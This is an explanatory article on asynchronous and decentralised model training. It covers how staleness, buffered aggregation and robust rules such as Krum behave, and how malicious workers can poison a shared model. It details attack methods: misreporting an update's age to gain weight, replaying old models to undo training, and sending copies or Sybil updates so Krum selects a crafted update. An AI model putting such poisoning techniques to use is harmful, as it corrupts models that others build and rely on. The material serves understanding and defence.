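# Poisoning and inconsistency from late and repeated updates in asynchronous decentralised training

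## How machines train one model together, and what a synchronised round guarantees

Asynchronous training fits one machine-learning model on many machines that do not wait for each other. Each machine works through its own data at its own speed and sends in a proposed change to the model whenever it has one. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many different people or organisations, and sometimes they exchange models directly, without a server. Engineers turned to asynchrony because otherwise every machine has to wait for the slowest one. But changes can then arrive late or twice, and different machines can compute them from different copies of the model. An attacker can use all three problems to corrupt the model. Ordinary synchronous training prevents most of these problems as a side effect of its design.

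### Workers, updates and versions

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that a measure of its error (the loss) goes down. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At step t a machine takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient g, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights w a short distance the other way:

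w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(w(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. A gradient describes the slope at one set of weights and is only approximately right at any other, which causes much of the trouble with late updates.

A worker, also called a client, node, peer or learner, is any machine that computes updates to the shared model. An operator spreads the work by sending batches of data to many workers or letting them use data they already hold. In the simplest scheme, each update is a gradient. To reduce communication, a worker can instead take several SGD steps before reporting, then send the difference between its starting and final weights. This difference is called a pseudo-gradient because the receiver treats it as a gradient. In some systems, workers send their whole local model instead. Each change to the shared model creates a new version.

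Machines can train one model together in two basic layouts. In the first, a server holds the model, sends it to the workers and combines what they return. In the second, the peer layout, each worker keeps its own copy, takes a local step and then averages its weights with those of a few neighbours in a network. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, point out that the peer layout has no global state of the model. It has only local models, which gradually converge if the process works.

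In *HOGWILD!* (2011), Niu, Recht and colleagues let the processors of a single computer read and overwrite the same weights in shared memory without locks. They showed that this does little harm when each update changes only a few of the weights, because collisions are then rare. That argument does not carry over to modern neural networks, where an update usually changes nearly all the weights. Even so, by 2012 large companies had workers sending gradients to central machines independently of each other. Federated learning, a term from 2016, extended distributed training to phones and hospitals, where the data stays with its owner. Its original algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, returned to synchronous rounds, in which the server picks some devices, each takes several local steps, and the server averages the results. Kairouz and colleagues estimate that a typical round on phones involves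 50 to 5,000 devices.

### Three rules for accepting updates

In synchronous training the server waits at a barrier until all n selected workers have reported on the current version. Then it averages:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/n) · [g₁(w(t)) + … + gₙ(w(t))]

In asynchronous training the server applies each update the moment it arrives. Other workers may have changed the model in the meantime, so the gradient may belong to an older version. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, write the rule as

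w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(w(t−τ))

Here τ is the update's staleness, the number of versions between the model a worker used to compute it and the model the server applies it to. When τ = 0, the rule is plain SGD.

Semi-synchronous training (many papers say semi-asynchronous) sits between the two. The server stores arriving updates in a buffer and averages them once it holds K:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/K) · [g₁(w(t−τ₁)) + … + g_K(w(t−τ_K))]

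This is the rule of FedBuff, which Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*. They found that K = 10 worked across their benchmarks without tuning. A buffer also reduces staleness, counted in versions, because the version changes less often. If no update is more than τ versions late when K = 1, none is more than ⌈τ/K⌉ versions late with a buffer of K updates. Other systems empty the buffer at fixed time intervals, as Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *PoiSAFL*.

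Nguyen and colleagues also used the buffer to protect privacy. Secure aggregation reveals only the combined total of several updates to the server, so it cannot hide individual updates if the server applies them one at a time. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of tampering, which a defender would want to do.

In an example with three workers, A needs two minutes per update, B needs five and C needs seven. All start from version 0 of the model, and transmission takes no time. Except under the barrier scheme, a worker that finishes an update immediately downloads the current version and starts again.

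| Minute | Who finishes | Barrier | Apply on arrival | Buffer of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A reports, then waits | A's update from version 0 makes version 1 (τ = 0) | A's update from version 0 goes into the buffer |
| 4 | A | A is idle | A's update from version 1 makes version 2 (τ = 0) | A's second update from version 0 fills the buffer and makes version 1 (τ = 0 for both) |
| 5 | B | B reports, then waits | B's update from version 0 makes version 3 (τ = 2) | B's update from version 0 goes into the buffer |
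| 6 | A | A is idle | A's update from version 2 makes version 4 (τ = 1) | A's update from version 1 fills the buffer and makes version 2 (τ = 1 for B, 0 for A) |
| 7 | C | C reports; the average of A, B and C makes version 1 | C's update from version 0 makes version 5 (τ = 4) | C's update from version 0 goes into the buffer and waits |

After seven minutes, the barrier has produced one version from three updates, and A has been idle for five of those minutes. The asynchronous server has produced five versions, three of them from A. The buffered server has produced two versions from four updates. A supplied three of those four, including both updates used in version 1, and C has had no influence so far.

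The idle time can be substantial. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, timed synchronous training on 100 workers. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of rounds, but the last one did so in only 30%, and the longest wait they saw was 310 seconds. To reduce the waiting, they kept the barrier but added b spare workers, so that the server uses the first N gradients out of N + b and discards the rest.

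### What the barrier guarantees

Nobody designed the barrier as a security measure. It still provides four guarantees.

- **Same version.** All workers start from identical weights, so two honest updates differ only because of the data behind them.
- **Each worker counts once.** The server has one slot per worker, and each slot has weight 1/n in the average.
- **Known contributors.** The server selects the workers for the round, so it can tell exactly who has reported and who has not.
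- **No late arrivals.** In the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, each worker sends a version number along with its gradient, and the server drops any gradient whose number is not the current one.

These guarantees cover only honest machines that follow the protocol. A malicious worker can put the current version number on a gradient it computed earlier. "Once" means once per registered identity, so someone who registers ten identities gets ten slots. The barrier gives a defender a known number of honest updates that are comparable with each other, so an odd update has a chance of standing out.

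| Guarantee | Barrier | Apply on arrival | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Each worker counts once | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless the buffer allows one slot per worker |
| Known contributors | Kept | Lost: each sender is visible, but there is no set to complete | Partly lost: the number is fixed, but order of arrival decides who is in it |
| No late arrivals | Kept | Lost, unless the server caps τ | Lost, unless the server caps τ |

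Plain asynchronous training gives up all four. The loss of the shared version can go further than the formula suggests, because large systems often split the weights across several servers. Chen and colleagues note that a worker may then read some weights before a change and others after it, so it gets a mixture that was never a version of the model. Staleness can also differ between layers within a single update. In their run with 40 workers on an 18-layer image model, average staleness was 14.5 in the top layer and 39 in the bottom one, because a worker reads the bottom layer first and sends its gradient last.

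Unequal counting skews the model even when every worker is honest. If A holds photographs of cats and C holds photographs of dogs, the asynchronous server in the example trains mostly on cats. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, call this heterogeneity amplification and show that a buffer does not remove it, because fast workers also contribute to the buffer more often. Their method stores the latest gradient from every worker and averages all of them each time a new one arrives. This gives every worker equal weight, but it reuses a slow worker's old gradient in each new version of the model until that worker sends another.

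In a synchronous round, the server knows which workers should contribute, so it can tell when an update is missing. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, count a missing update as zero and continue. An asynchronous server has no deadline after which an update counts as missing. A worker that has sent nothing for an hour may be slow, broken, or malicious and waiting for a good time to send a harmful update.

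A synchronous round guarantees less when peers train without a central server, because each peer has its own copy of the model and, in a sparse network, no single machine sees every peer's updates.

### Poisoning and Byzantine workers

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. Kairouz and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and the worker's software computes an update from them as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the worker and changes the update itself, for instance by reversing its sign. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since poisoned data also results in a changed update. Kairouz and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, but they knew of no proof.

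Attacks also differ in aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning plants a chosen behaviour, called a backdoor, and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. For example, a classifier might label every green car a bird but score normally on everything else. Backdoors are harder to notice because overall accuracy stays high, and defences against untargeted attacks often miss them. Kairouz and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with 10% of the devices installed a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors. The two aims can overlap, since an attack on a feature that happens to appear in every test example lowers accuracy everywhere.

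A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The name comes from a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The worker need not be malicious, so a machine with faulty memory also counts. Proofs in this field usually assume the worst case, though. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, for example, the Byzantine workers see every other worker's update, know how the server combines them, and plan together.

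### Combining updates when some may be false

One such worker is enough to control an ordinary average. Suppose each update is a single number, and four honest workers send 2, 3, 4 and 7, whose mean is 4. A fifth worker that has seen these numbers and wants the average to be −6 sends 5 × (−6) − 16 = −46. The average is then −6, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that a single Byzantine worker can make any weighted sum of updates, with fixed non-zero weights, take any value the attacker likes.

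Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits a minority's influence on the result. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules, the median and the trimmed mean, applied separately to each weight. Blanchard and colleagues introduced another, Krum. The results below show each rule applied to the same five numbers.

| Rule | What it does | Arithmetic | Result |
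|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages everything | (−46 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 7) / 5 | −6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value | −46, 2, **3**, 4, 7 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest share (here one each), averages the rest | (2 + 3 + 4) / 3 | 3 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | Score of 3: (3−2)² + (3−4)² = 2, the lowest | 3 |

With n workers, of which at most f are Byzantine, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, here two. It uses the update with the lowest score as the step. Two colluding workers can defeat a simpler version that measures the distance to all the other updates. One sends a vector far away, which shifts the centre of the whole group towards it, and the other sends a vector at the new centre, which is then selected. Counting only the nearest updates removes the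 distant vector's influence. The original proof requires 2f + 2 < n.

All three robust rules return 3 where the honest average is 4. Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure it as the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, in the worst case over all possible inputs. If f of the n workers are Byzantine, no rule can get this ratio below f/(n − 2f). With 100 workers, that limit is 0.125 for 10 Byzantine workers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49, and at 50 no guarantee is possible. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had already preferred it to Krum for years. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

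Even within these limits, a robust rule can point the wrong way. A toy example in *Fall of Empires* (2019) has three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two Byzantine ones, −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which comes from an honest worker, as the theory guarantees, but has the wrong sign. The same paper defeats Krum, under certain conditions, by having all the Byzantine workers send the same small vector pointing backwards. Identical vectors are at distance zero from each other, which lowers their scores, so a rule that favours agreement is vulnerable to copies.

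These rules depend on the barrier more than their formulas show. The proof for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent estimates of the gradient at the current weights, but a stale update estimates the gradient at older weights. The bound of Bareilles and colleagues scales with the variance of the honest updates, so the same rule permits a larger error if those updates vary more because workers started from different versions of the model. Because f counts updates in the batch, one Byzantine worker that fills three places in a buffer uses up three of the f. When the server applies each update on arrival, it has no batch to compare, and the median of a single update is just that update. Gao and colleagues argue that the standard rules therefore do not transfer directly to asynchronous training.

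## Late updates: why they are accepted and what they do to the model

In the example with three workers, C's first update reaches the asynchronous server with a staleness of 4. The server can discard the update, apply it in full, apply it with a smaller weight, or alter it before applying it. Then it sends C the newest version of the model, and C starts again.

C's next update will be late too. In the seven minutes C needs, A finishes at least three updates and B at least one, so every update from C has a staleness of at least 4. A server that rejects updates this late therefore loses all of C's data and wastes all of C's computing time.

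In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured this loss at Meta while training a next-word prediction model on phones. Training times differed between phones by a factor of more than 100. With 1,000 phones per synchronous round, the average round lasted 21 times as long as the average phone's training. Operators often shorten the wait by selecting more phones than they need and discarding the slowest phones' updates, much as Chen and colleagues did with spare workers. But the slow phones tended to have the most training examples. Discarding their updates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 53% for phones in the 99th percentile. Asynchronous training kept the late updates, avoided this bias and reached the target loss almost five times faster.

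If a server applies every update on arrival and keeps n workers constantly busy, average staleness is n − 1, whatever the workers' speeds. This is because each time the server applies one update, the unfinished updates on the other n − 1 workers become one version older. The operator can reduce staleness by running fewer workers at once or by changing the model less often. Alahyane and Comte (2025), in *Optimizing Asynchronous Federated Learning*, modelled the trade-off between staleness and speed and found that minimising staleness alone slows the system down drastically.

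### How delay alone can make training diverge

The simplest example has one weight w and the loss w²/2. The minimum is at 0 and the gradient at w is w itself. With fresh gradients, each step multiplies w by 1 − η, so w shrinks towards 0 for any learning rate η between 0 and 2. Now let every gradient arrive τ versions late, as happens when τ + 1 equally fast workers take turns:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η w(t−τ)

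This sequence dies out only if

η < 2 sin(π / (2(2τ+1)))

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved the limit in *PipeMare* for the more general loss λw²/2, where it is λ times smaller. For λ = 1, the derivation starts from a solution of the form w(t) = zᵗ, where z may be a complex number. This requires z^(τ+1) − z^τ + η = 0, and w tends to zero only if every such z has absolute value below 1. As η grows, the first z to reach absolute value 1 does so at the angle θ = π/(2τ+1). The equation then gives η = |z − 1| = 2 sin(θ/2), which is the limit above.

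The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 for τ = 1, about 0.35 for τ = 4 and about 0.15 for τ = 10. The table shows runs above and below the limit. All runs start at w = 1, and in the delayed runs the first two gradients are both computed at that point.

| Step | η = 1.5, no delay | η = 0.5, τ = 1 | η = 1, τ = 1 | η = 1.5, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
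| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −2.00 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 1 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0 | −4.44 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −1 | −5.94 |

With a learning rate of 1.5, training converges when updates arrive without delay but fails to converge when they are one version late. With a learning rate of exactly 1, the same delay makes the model cycle indefinitely.

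Step 2 of the last column shows why. The model is at −0.5 and should move up, but the arriving gradient was computed at w = 1, where moving down was right, and it pushes the model to −2. A malicious worker that reversed the sign of a fresh gradient would also push the model down, but only half as hard. Every worker here is honest and every gradient is correct for the version it came from, so delay alone can make an update harmful. An attacker could therefore try to pass off malicious updates as late ones.

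Yang and colleagues simulated the same loss with random noise added and a learning rate of 0.2. At τ = 10, where this rate is above the limit, the model quickly diverged. In a regression with 12 weights, the largest safe learning rate again fell in proportion to 1/τ. A real system can usually tolerate a higher learning rate than the example because only some of its updates are very late.

### Smaller weights and age limits

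The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps with older updates. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, introduced an early version called FedAsync. Each worker sends its whole local model, w_new, and the server mixes it into the shared one:

w(t+1) = (1 − α s(τ)) w(t) + α s(τ) w_new

Here α is a fixed mixing rate between 0 and 1, and s(τ) is a weight that falls with staleness. Xie and colleagues compared a constant s = 1 with two alternatives:

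- polynomial: s(τ) = (τ + 1)^(−a)
- hinge: s(τ) = 1 up to τ = b, then 1 / (a(τ − b) + 1)

With the settings they used for image classification, the two behave very differently.

| Staleness | Polynomial, a = 0.5 | Hinge, a = 10, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.008 |

They divided the training data among 100 simulated devices and drew each update's staleness at random, with a maximum of 4 or 16. Greater staleness slowed training, but not catastrophically, and giving staler updates less weight always worked better than giving every update the same weight.

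Such weights do not guarantee stability. For w²/2 with η = 1 and τ = 4, the polynomial weight reduces the effective learning rate to 0.45, which is still above the limit of 0.35. A weight of 1/(τ + 1) reduces it to 0.2, which is stable. When every update is late, the weight has to fall about as fast as 1/τ to keep training stable, which makes the steps very small.

Mixing in whole models causes a further problem. Write Δ for the change the worker made, so that w_new = w(t−τ) + Δ, and α for the full mixing weight. FedAsync's rule then becomes

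w(t+1) = w(t) + αΔ − α [w(t) − w(t−τ)]

The last term undoes a share α of what the other workers have contributed since the late worker downloaded the model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *FedASMU*, describe this as dragging the model back to an earlier state. Their server discards any update staler than a fixed limit and adjusts the weights of the remaining updates during training. Workers can also fetch a newer model partway through their local work and blend it in.

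A hard limit on staleness excludes the worst cases, and convergence proofs often need one, including the proof for FedAsync. But it brings back the bias that Huba and colleagues measured. For example, with a limit of 3, C would never contribute.

Giving late updates small weights also discards information, only more gradually. Askin, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reviving Stale Updates* with 1,000 simulated clients, 10% of them active at any time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a server that only reduced the weight of late updates reached 53.6% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for FedBuff, the buffered method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to down-weighting, because the researchers tuned FedBuff but gave the down-weighting server the settings of their own method. On a handwriting task, down-weighting did slightly better than FedBuff, 75.1% to 74.4%.

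### Correcting the direction with momentum

Another approach keeps the late update at full size and tries to compensate for the model's movement using momentum, a running average of recent steps that many optimisers already keep. If the model has been moving steadily in one direction, it will probably continue that way for the next few versions. A worker can then compute its gradient at a point slightly further in that direction, closer to where the model will be when the update arrives.

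Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, adapted a classical optimisation method by Yurii Nesterov for this purpose. With d(t) = γ [w(t) − w(t−1)] as the look-ahead, their rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + d(t) − η(1 − γ) ∇f(w(t−τ) + d(t−τ))

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss. The momentum coefficient γ is close to 1, 0.99 in most of the experiments. The factor 1 − γ keeps each new gradient small, so the direction of travel changes slowly and an old look-ahead still points roughly the right way. They proved that the two directions align as γ approaches 1, and that training converges for convex, smooth losses with a fixed delay. In a test without the factor 1 − γ, staleness severely disrupted training.

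They tested the rule on pipelines, in which each machine holds only a few consecutive layers of the model. Data pass forward through the machines and gradients pass back. An asynchronous machine keeps changing its layers while it waits for the gradients of earlier data to return. With eight machines, gradients reach the first one seven versions late and the last one with no delay. A language model of 134 million parameters reached these perplexities after 50,000 steps on text from Wikipedia:

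| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Synchronous (GPipe) | 30.6 |
| Asynchronous, no correction (PipeDream) | 99.5 |
| Asynchronous, smaller steps and estimated old weights (PipeMare) | 71.4 |
| Asynchronous, Nesterov correction | 27.7 |

The corrected method also beat the synchronous one on a one-billion-parameter model. It needs extra memory because each machine keeps a copy of its weights for every batch in transit. A variant without these copies came close to the synchronous result on two of three datasets but did much worse on the third, scoring 108 against the synchronous method's 65.

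Pluralis, the company behind this research, applied the variant without copies to SWARM, a framework for training pipelines over the internet with several workers per stage. Ordinary SWARM makes the workers in a stage wait for each other. In the asynchronous version, workers change their own weights after every small batch and synchronise only occasionally. Ajanthan and colleagues found this version unstable even at a lower learning rate, but the Nesterov correction made it stable and better than the synchronous original. Pluralis' *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* reports running times up to 45.9% shorter and stable training under artificial network delays. These tests covered speed and accidental delay but included no malicious workers.

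A late update can be right for some parts of the model and wrong for others. Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, therefore correct each block of weights separately. They work with DiLoCo, a method in which each worker trains a language model for many steps before it sends a pseudo-gradient. For every block, the server computes c, the cosine of the angle between the late update and the current momentum. If c is high enough, it leaves the block alone. If c is positive but low, it turns the block slightly towards the momentum without changing its length. If c is negative, it removes part of the opposing component:

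corrected Δ = Δ − β c ‖Δ‖ v

Here v is the unit vector in the direction of the momentum, and β is the fraction of the opposing component that the server removes. For example, let Δ = (−3, 4), v = (1, 0) and β = 0.5. Then c = −0.6 and ‖Δ‖ = 5. The server halves the component that opposes the momentum and keeps the rest, so the corrected update is (−1.5, 4).

In one experiment, five workers each trained on a different language, and the slowest took ten times as long per step as the fastest. The fastest worker supplied 58.2% of all updates, with an average staleness of 0.72. The two slowest together supplied 12%, with average staleness of 14.4 and 16.5. Al Asif and colleagues then varied the speeds and compared HeLoCo with synchronous DiLoCo, first after training on the same amount of text and then after the same running time.

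| Seconds per step for the five workers | HeLoCo loss, same text | Synchronous loss, same text | HeLoCo loss after the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.50 | 6.62 | 1.8% lower |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 15 | 6.66 | 6.62 | 22.1% lower |
| 1, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 7.64 | 6.62 | 0.3% higher |

Asynchrony helps most when one slow worker would hold up four fast ones. When four of the five are slow, the correction cannot make up for the staleness, and even the time advantage disappears. Al Asif and colleagues suggest that discarding very late updates may sometimes be better than correcting them. Their models had only 15 million parameters, so the percentages may not apply to large language models.

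### Judging a late update by its content

The number of versions is a crude measure of an update's age, because ten versions can change the model a great deal early in training but hardly change it near the end. *FedPSA* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a comparison of how the worker's model and the server's model behave.

The comparison uses parameter sensitivity, the change in loss that would result from setting one weight to zero. For weight θᵢ, with gradient gᵢ and average squared gradient Fᵢ, they approximate it as

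sᵢ ≈ | gᵢθᵢ − ½ Fᵢθᵢ² |

Every worker computes these sensitivities on the same small batch of data, which can be pure noise. It compresses them to 16 numbers with a random projection distributed by the server, and sends this sketch with its update. The server computes the cosine similarity κ between the worker's sketch and its own. Once its buffer is full, it weights each update in proportion to exp(κ/T). The temperature T starts at 5.5, where the weights are nearly equal, and falls towards 0.5 as updates become smaller, so the weighting favours updates with higher κ more strongly near the end of training.

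Lu and colleagues used 50 clients and a buffer of five. On CIFAR-100, a harder image set with 100 classes, FedPSA reached 30.5% accuracy against FedBuff's 26.0% when the clients' data were most alike. When every client took five times as long to respond, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points with FedPSA and 2.4 with FedBuff. On CIFAR-10, FedPSA was 3.7 points more accurate than FedBuff when clients held very different images, but half a point less accurate when they held similar ones.

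κ is a weak test of a single update. Its correlation with how well a worker's gradient agreed with the server's was only 0.19. The correlation rose to 0.76 when Lu and colleagues grouped updates by κ and averaged each group. κ may be enough to improve an average over thousands of honest updates, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular update is harmful.

Askin and colleagues instead extract what a late model has learned and discard its outdated position. Their method, FedRevive, uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The server has no training data, so a small generator network produces artificial inputs. The server then trains a copy of the current model to give the same answers on them as the eight most recently received worker models. The resulting change, Δ_KD, starts from the current weights, so it is not stale in the usual sense. The server combines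 it with the worker's raw update Δ:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η [(1 − β(τ)) Δ + β(τ) Δ_KD]

The share β(τ) grows with staleness, so the server applies a fresh update almost unchanged and a very late one mostly through distillation. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, FedRevive reached 81.5%, compared with 53.6% for down-weighting. On a task of sorting news posts by topic, it trained faster than FedBuff for most of the run but ended slightly lower, at 67.5% against 67.9%. Distillation also adds work for the server, and the main timings are based on the assumption that this work does not delay training.

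### What the server knows about an update's age

Several of these formulas depend on the staleness τ, so it matters how the server obtains it. In the published algorithm for FedAsync, the server sends each worker a model with its version number. The worker returns that number with its result, and the server uses it to calculate τ. Nothing in the algorithm checks that the returned number is correct. *AsyncFedED* (2022), which uses FedAsync as a baseline, has "the server or clients" record the time of download, without specifying which. In Meta's system, the server itself records which version each client starts from. It multiplies the client's update by 1/√(1 + τ) and stops clients that exceed a maximum staleness.

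If the server believes whatever the worker reports, the formulas show how much a lie is worth.

| Remedy | What a false report gains |
|---|---|
| Polynomial weight, a = 0.5 | A staleness of 15 reported as 0 raises the weight from 0.25 to 1 |
| Hinge weight, a = 10, b = 4 | A staleness of 16 reported as 4 raises the weight from 1/121 to 1 |
| Hard limit of 10 | A staleness of 15 reported as 10 turns a rejection into an acceptance |
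| Distillation (FedRevive) | A late update reported as fresh goes in raw, with almost no distillation |
| Momentum correction (Nesterov, HeLoCo) | Nothing, because the correction does not use a reported age |
| Parameter sensitivity (FedPSA) | A false sketch can double an update's weight late in training |

FedAsync is especially vulnerable to late updates because workers send whole models. Suppose α is 0.9, the starting value in one of its experiments, and a worker sends back the model it downloaded 15 versions ago, unchanged, but reports it as new. The server then moves 90% of the way back to that old model, so a single message undoes most of the work of 15 updates. If the worker reported the true version number and the server applied the polynomial weight, the server would move back only 22.5% of the way.

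In FedPSA, a worker can gain extra weight without lying about its version. It has the shared batch, the projection and a recent copy of the global model, so it can compute a sketch that closely matches the server's and attach it to any update. Suppose its κ is 1 and the four honest updates in the buffer each score 0.5. At the starting temperature, its update gets a weight of 21%, barely above an equal share of 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets 40%. The server could prevent this by rebuilding each worker's model from the update and computing the sensitivities itself, but it would have to do extra work and store old versions.

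With momentum correction, a worker gains nothing by lying about the age of its updates. But the server compares each update with a momentum built from earlier updates, and in the experiment with five languages, more than half of those came from one worker. If that worker were malicious, it could shift the momentum and so change how the server corrects the other workers' updates.

When the server records version numbers itself, a worker cannot simply report a false one, but the record shows only which version the worker downloaded last. A worker can compute an update from version 80, hold it until it has downloaded version 100, and send it when the model reaches version 101. The server then records a staleness of 1, although the true figure is 21. The recorded staleness is therefore a minimum. It also doesn't distinguish a slow worker from one that delayed its update on purpose. Who does the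 measuring also matters for weights based on other quantities, such as the number of tokens used to compute an update in Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2026 system for training language models.

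## Repeated updates: resent, replayed and copied

A late update can do harm even if it counts only once. In an asynchronous system, an update can also count several times, because the server no longer has one slot per worker that closes when full. Repetition can be accidental or deliberate.

### Four routes to double counting

The most common cause of a repeated update is a lost reply. A worker sends an update and the server applies it, but the server's acknowledgement is lost. The worker cannot distinguish this from a lost update, so it sends the update again. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) deals with this problem in SwitchML, a synchronous system in which a network switch adds up the workers' updates piece by piece. Without a safeguard, the switch would add a resent piece twice. If it had already reused that piece's memory for the next piece, it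 would add the old numbers to the wrong part of the model.

When peers train without a server, the same change can reach a peer by two paths. Suppose peer A sends its change a to B and C, which each add a change of their own and forward the sum to D. If D adds up what it receives, it gets (a + b) + (a + c) = 2a + b + c, which counts a twice even though no peer resent a message. In *DRACO*, which presents a method for training over wireless links, Jeong and Kountouris note that peers often deliver duplicated content if they always forward their merged models. In DRACO, each peer broadcasts only its own latest change, so peers don't forward each other's changes.

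An attacker can also replay an old message that was genuine when first sent. The message may be the attacker's own update or one intercepted from an honest worker.

Finally, a worker can copy another worker's update and send it under its own name, or one participant can send the same update from several Sybil identities. The motive may be sabotage or, where contributors earn rewards, a wish to collect them without doing the computation. Gauntlet, a scoring system for open training runs, tests for copied work for this second reason.

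### Applying one gradient twice

For the loss w²/2 used earlier, the gradient at w is w itself. With a learning rate of 1.2 and no delay, one step from w = 1 gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.2. If the server applies the same gradient again, w becomes −0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4, and the error is larger than at the start. A second step with a fresh gradient would have reduced the error to 0.04.

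Applying k copies of a gradient has the same effect as applying it once with k times the learning rate, so for this loss that effective rate must stay below 2. At a learning rate of 1.2, applying every update twice moves w from 1 to −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74, and training diverges. At a rate of 0.2, a duplicate speeds up training, because the first copy moves w from 1 to 0.8 and the second moves it to 0.6. Duplicates are most dangerous when the learning rate is already close to the limit.

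Giving older updates less weight helps only a little, because a duplicate that arrives straight away is just one version old. FedAsync's polynomial weight for τ = 1 is 0.71, which would leave w at −1.05 instead of −1.4. A replay can do more damage if the attacker waits. After two honest steps w is 0.04, but replaying the first gradient, which was 1, at full weight moves w to −1.16, further from the minimum than where training began.

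This is a calculation on a toy problem, not a measurement. Few experiments seem to isolate replayed or duplicated updates in asynchronous training, though in one on SENTINEL, a checking scheme for open training runs, workers send past values. Two other experiments come close to isolating them.

Weintraub, Banner and Orda (2025), in *Distributed Training under Packet Loss*, trained the language model LLaMA-2 7B on 64 accelerators and randomly dropped pieces of the gradient. Whenever a piece went missing, the program reused the corresponding piece from the previous step. Perplexity on held-out text rose by 1.17% when 10% of pieces went missing and by 6.65% when 40% did. The simulation also dropped pieces of the updated weights, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the reused gradients. Training was synchronous and the drops were random, whereas an attacker could choose which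 gradient to repeat and when.

In the other experiment, which was asynchronous, Jeong and Kountouris had 25 honest peers learn to recognise handwritten characters and capped the number of messages each peer could receive per period. With a high cap, performance oscillated, which they attribute to "excessive redundant updates". With a very low cap, learning slowed because peers missed useful updates. The redundant updates probably include frequent, similar updates as well as exact duplicates.

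### Copies among the updates a server compares

A buffered server compares several updates before it changes the model, and duplicates distort the comparison. For example, the mean and the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are both 3. Three extra copies of the 5 raise the mean to 3.75 and the median to 4.5, so the median moves twice as far, even though it is more robust to extreme values. It is robust because it ignores how far away those values are, but it still depends on how many values lie on each side, and copies change that number.

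Krum, which picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, is even easier to move. With the five original values and f = 1, the values 2, 3 and 4 tie with a score of 2, while 1 and 5 score 5 and cannot be picked. Adding two copies of the 5 brings the total to seven updates. Krum's proof allows at most f = 2 for seven updates, and with that setting each score covers the three nearest updates.

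| Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 5 (each of the three) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Krum now picks 5, even though the two copies are within the number of bad updates it is supposed to tolerate. Under Blanchard and colleagues' definition, f copies of an update add f zeros to its score, so only n − 2f − 2 other distances contribute to the score instead of n − f − 2. With 25 workers and five copies, 13 distances contribute instead of 18.

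Attackers can use this to get their own update accepted. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, describes an attack in which colluding workers first test a crafted model against Krum themselves. They adjust the model to get Krum to select it, and add more crafted models if that fails.

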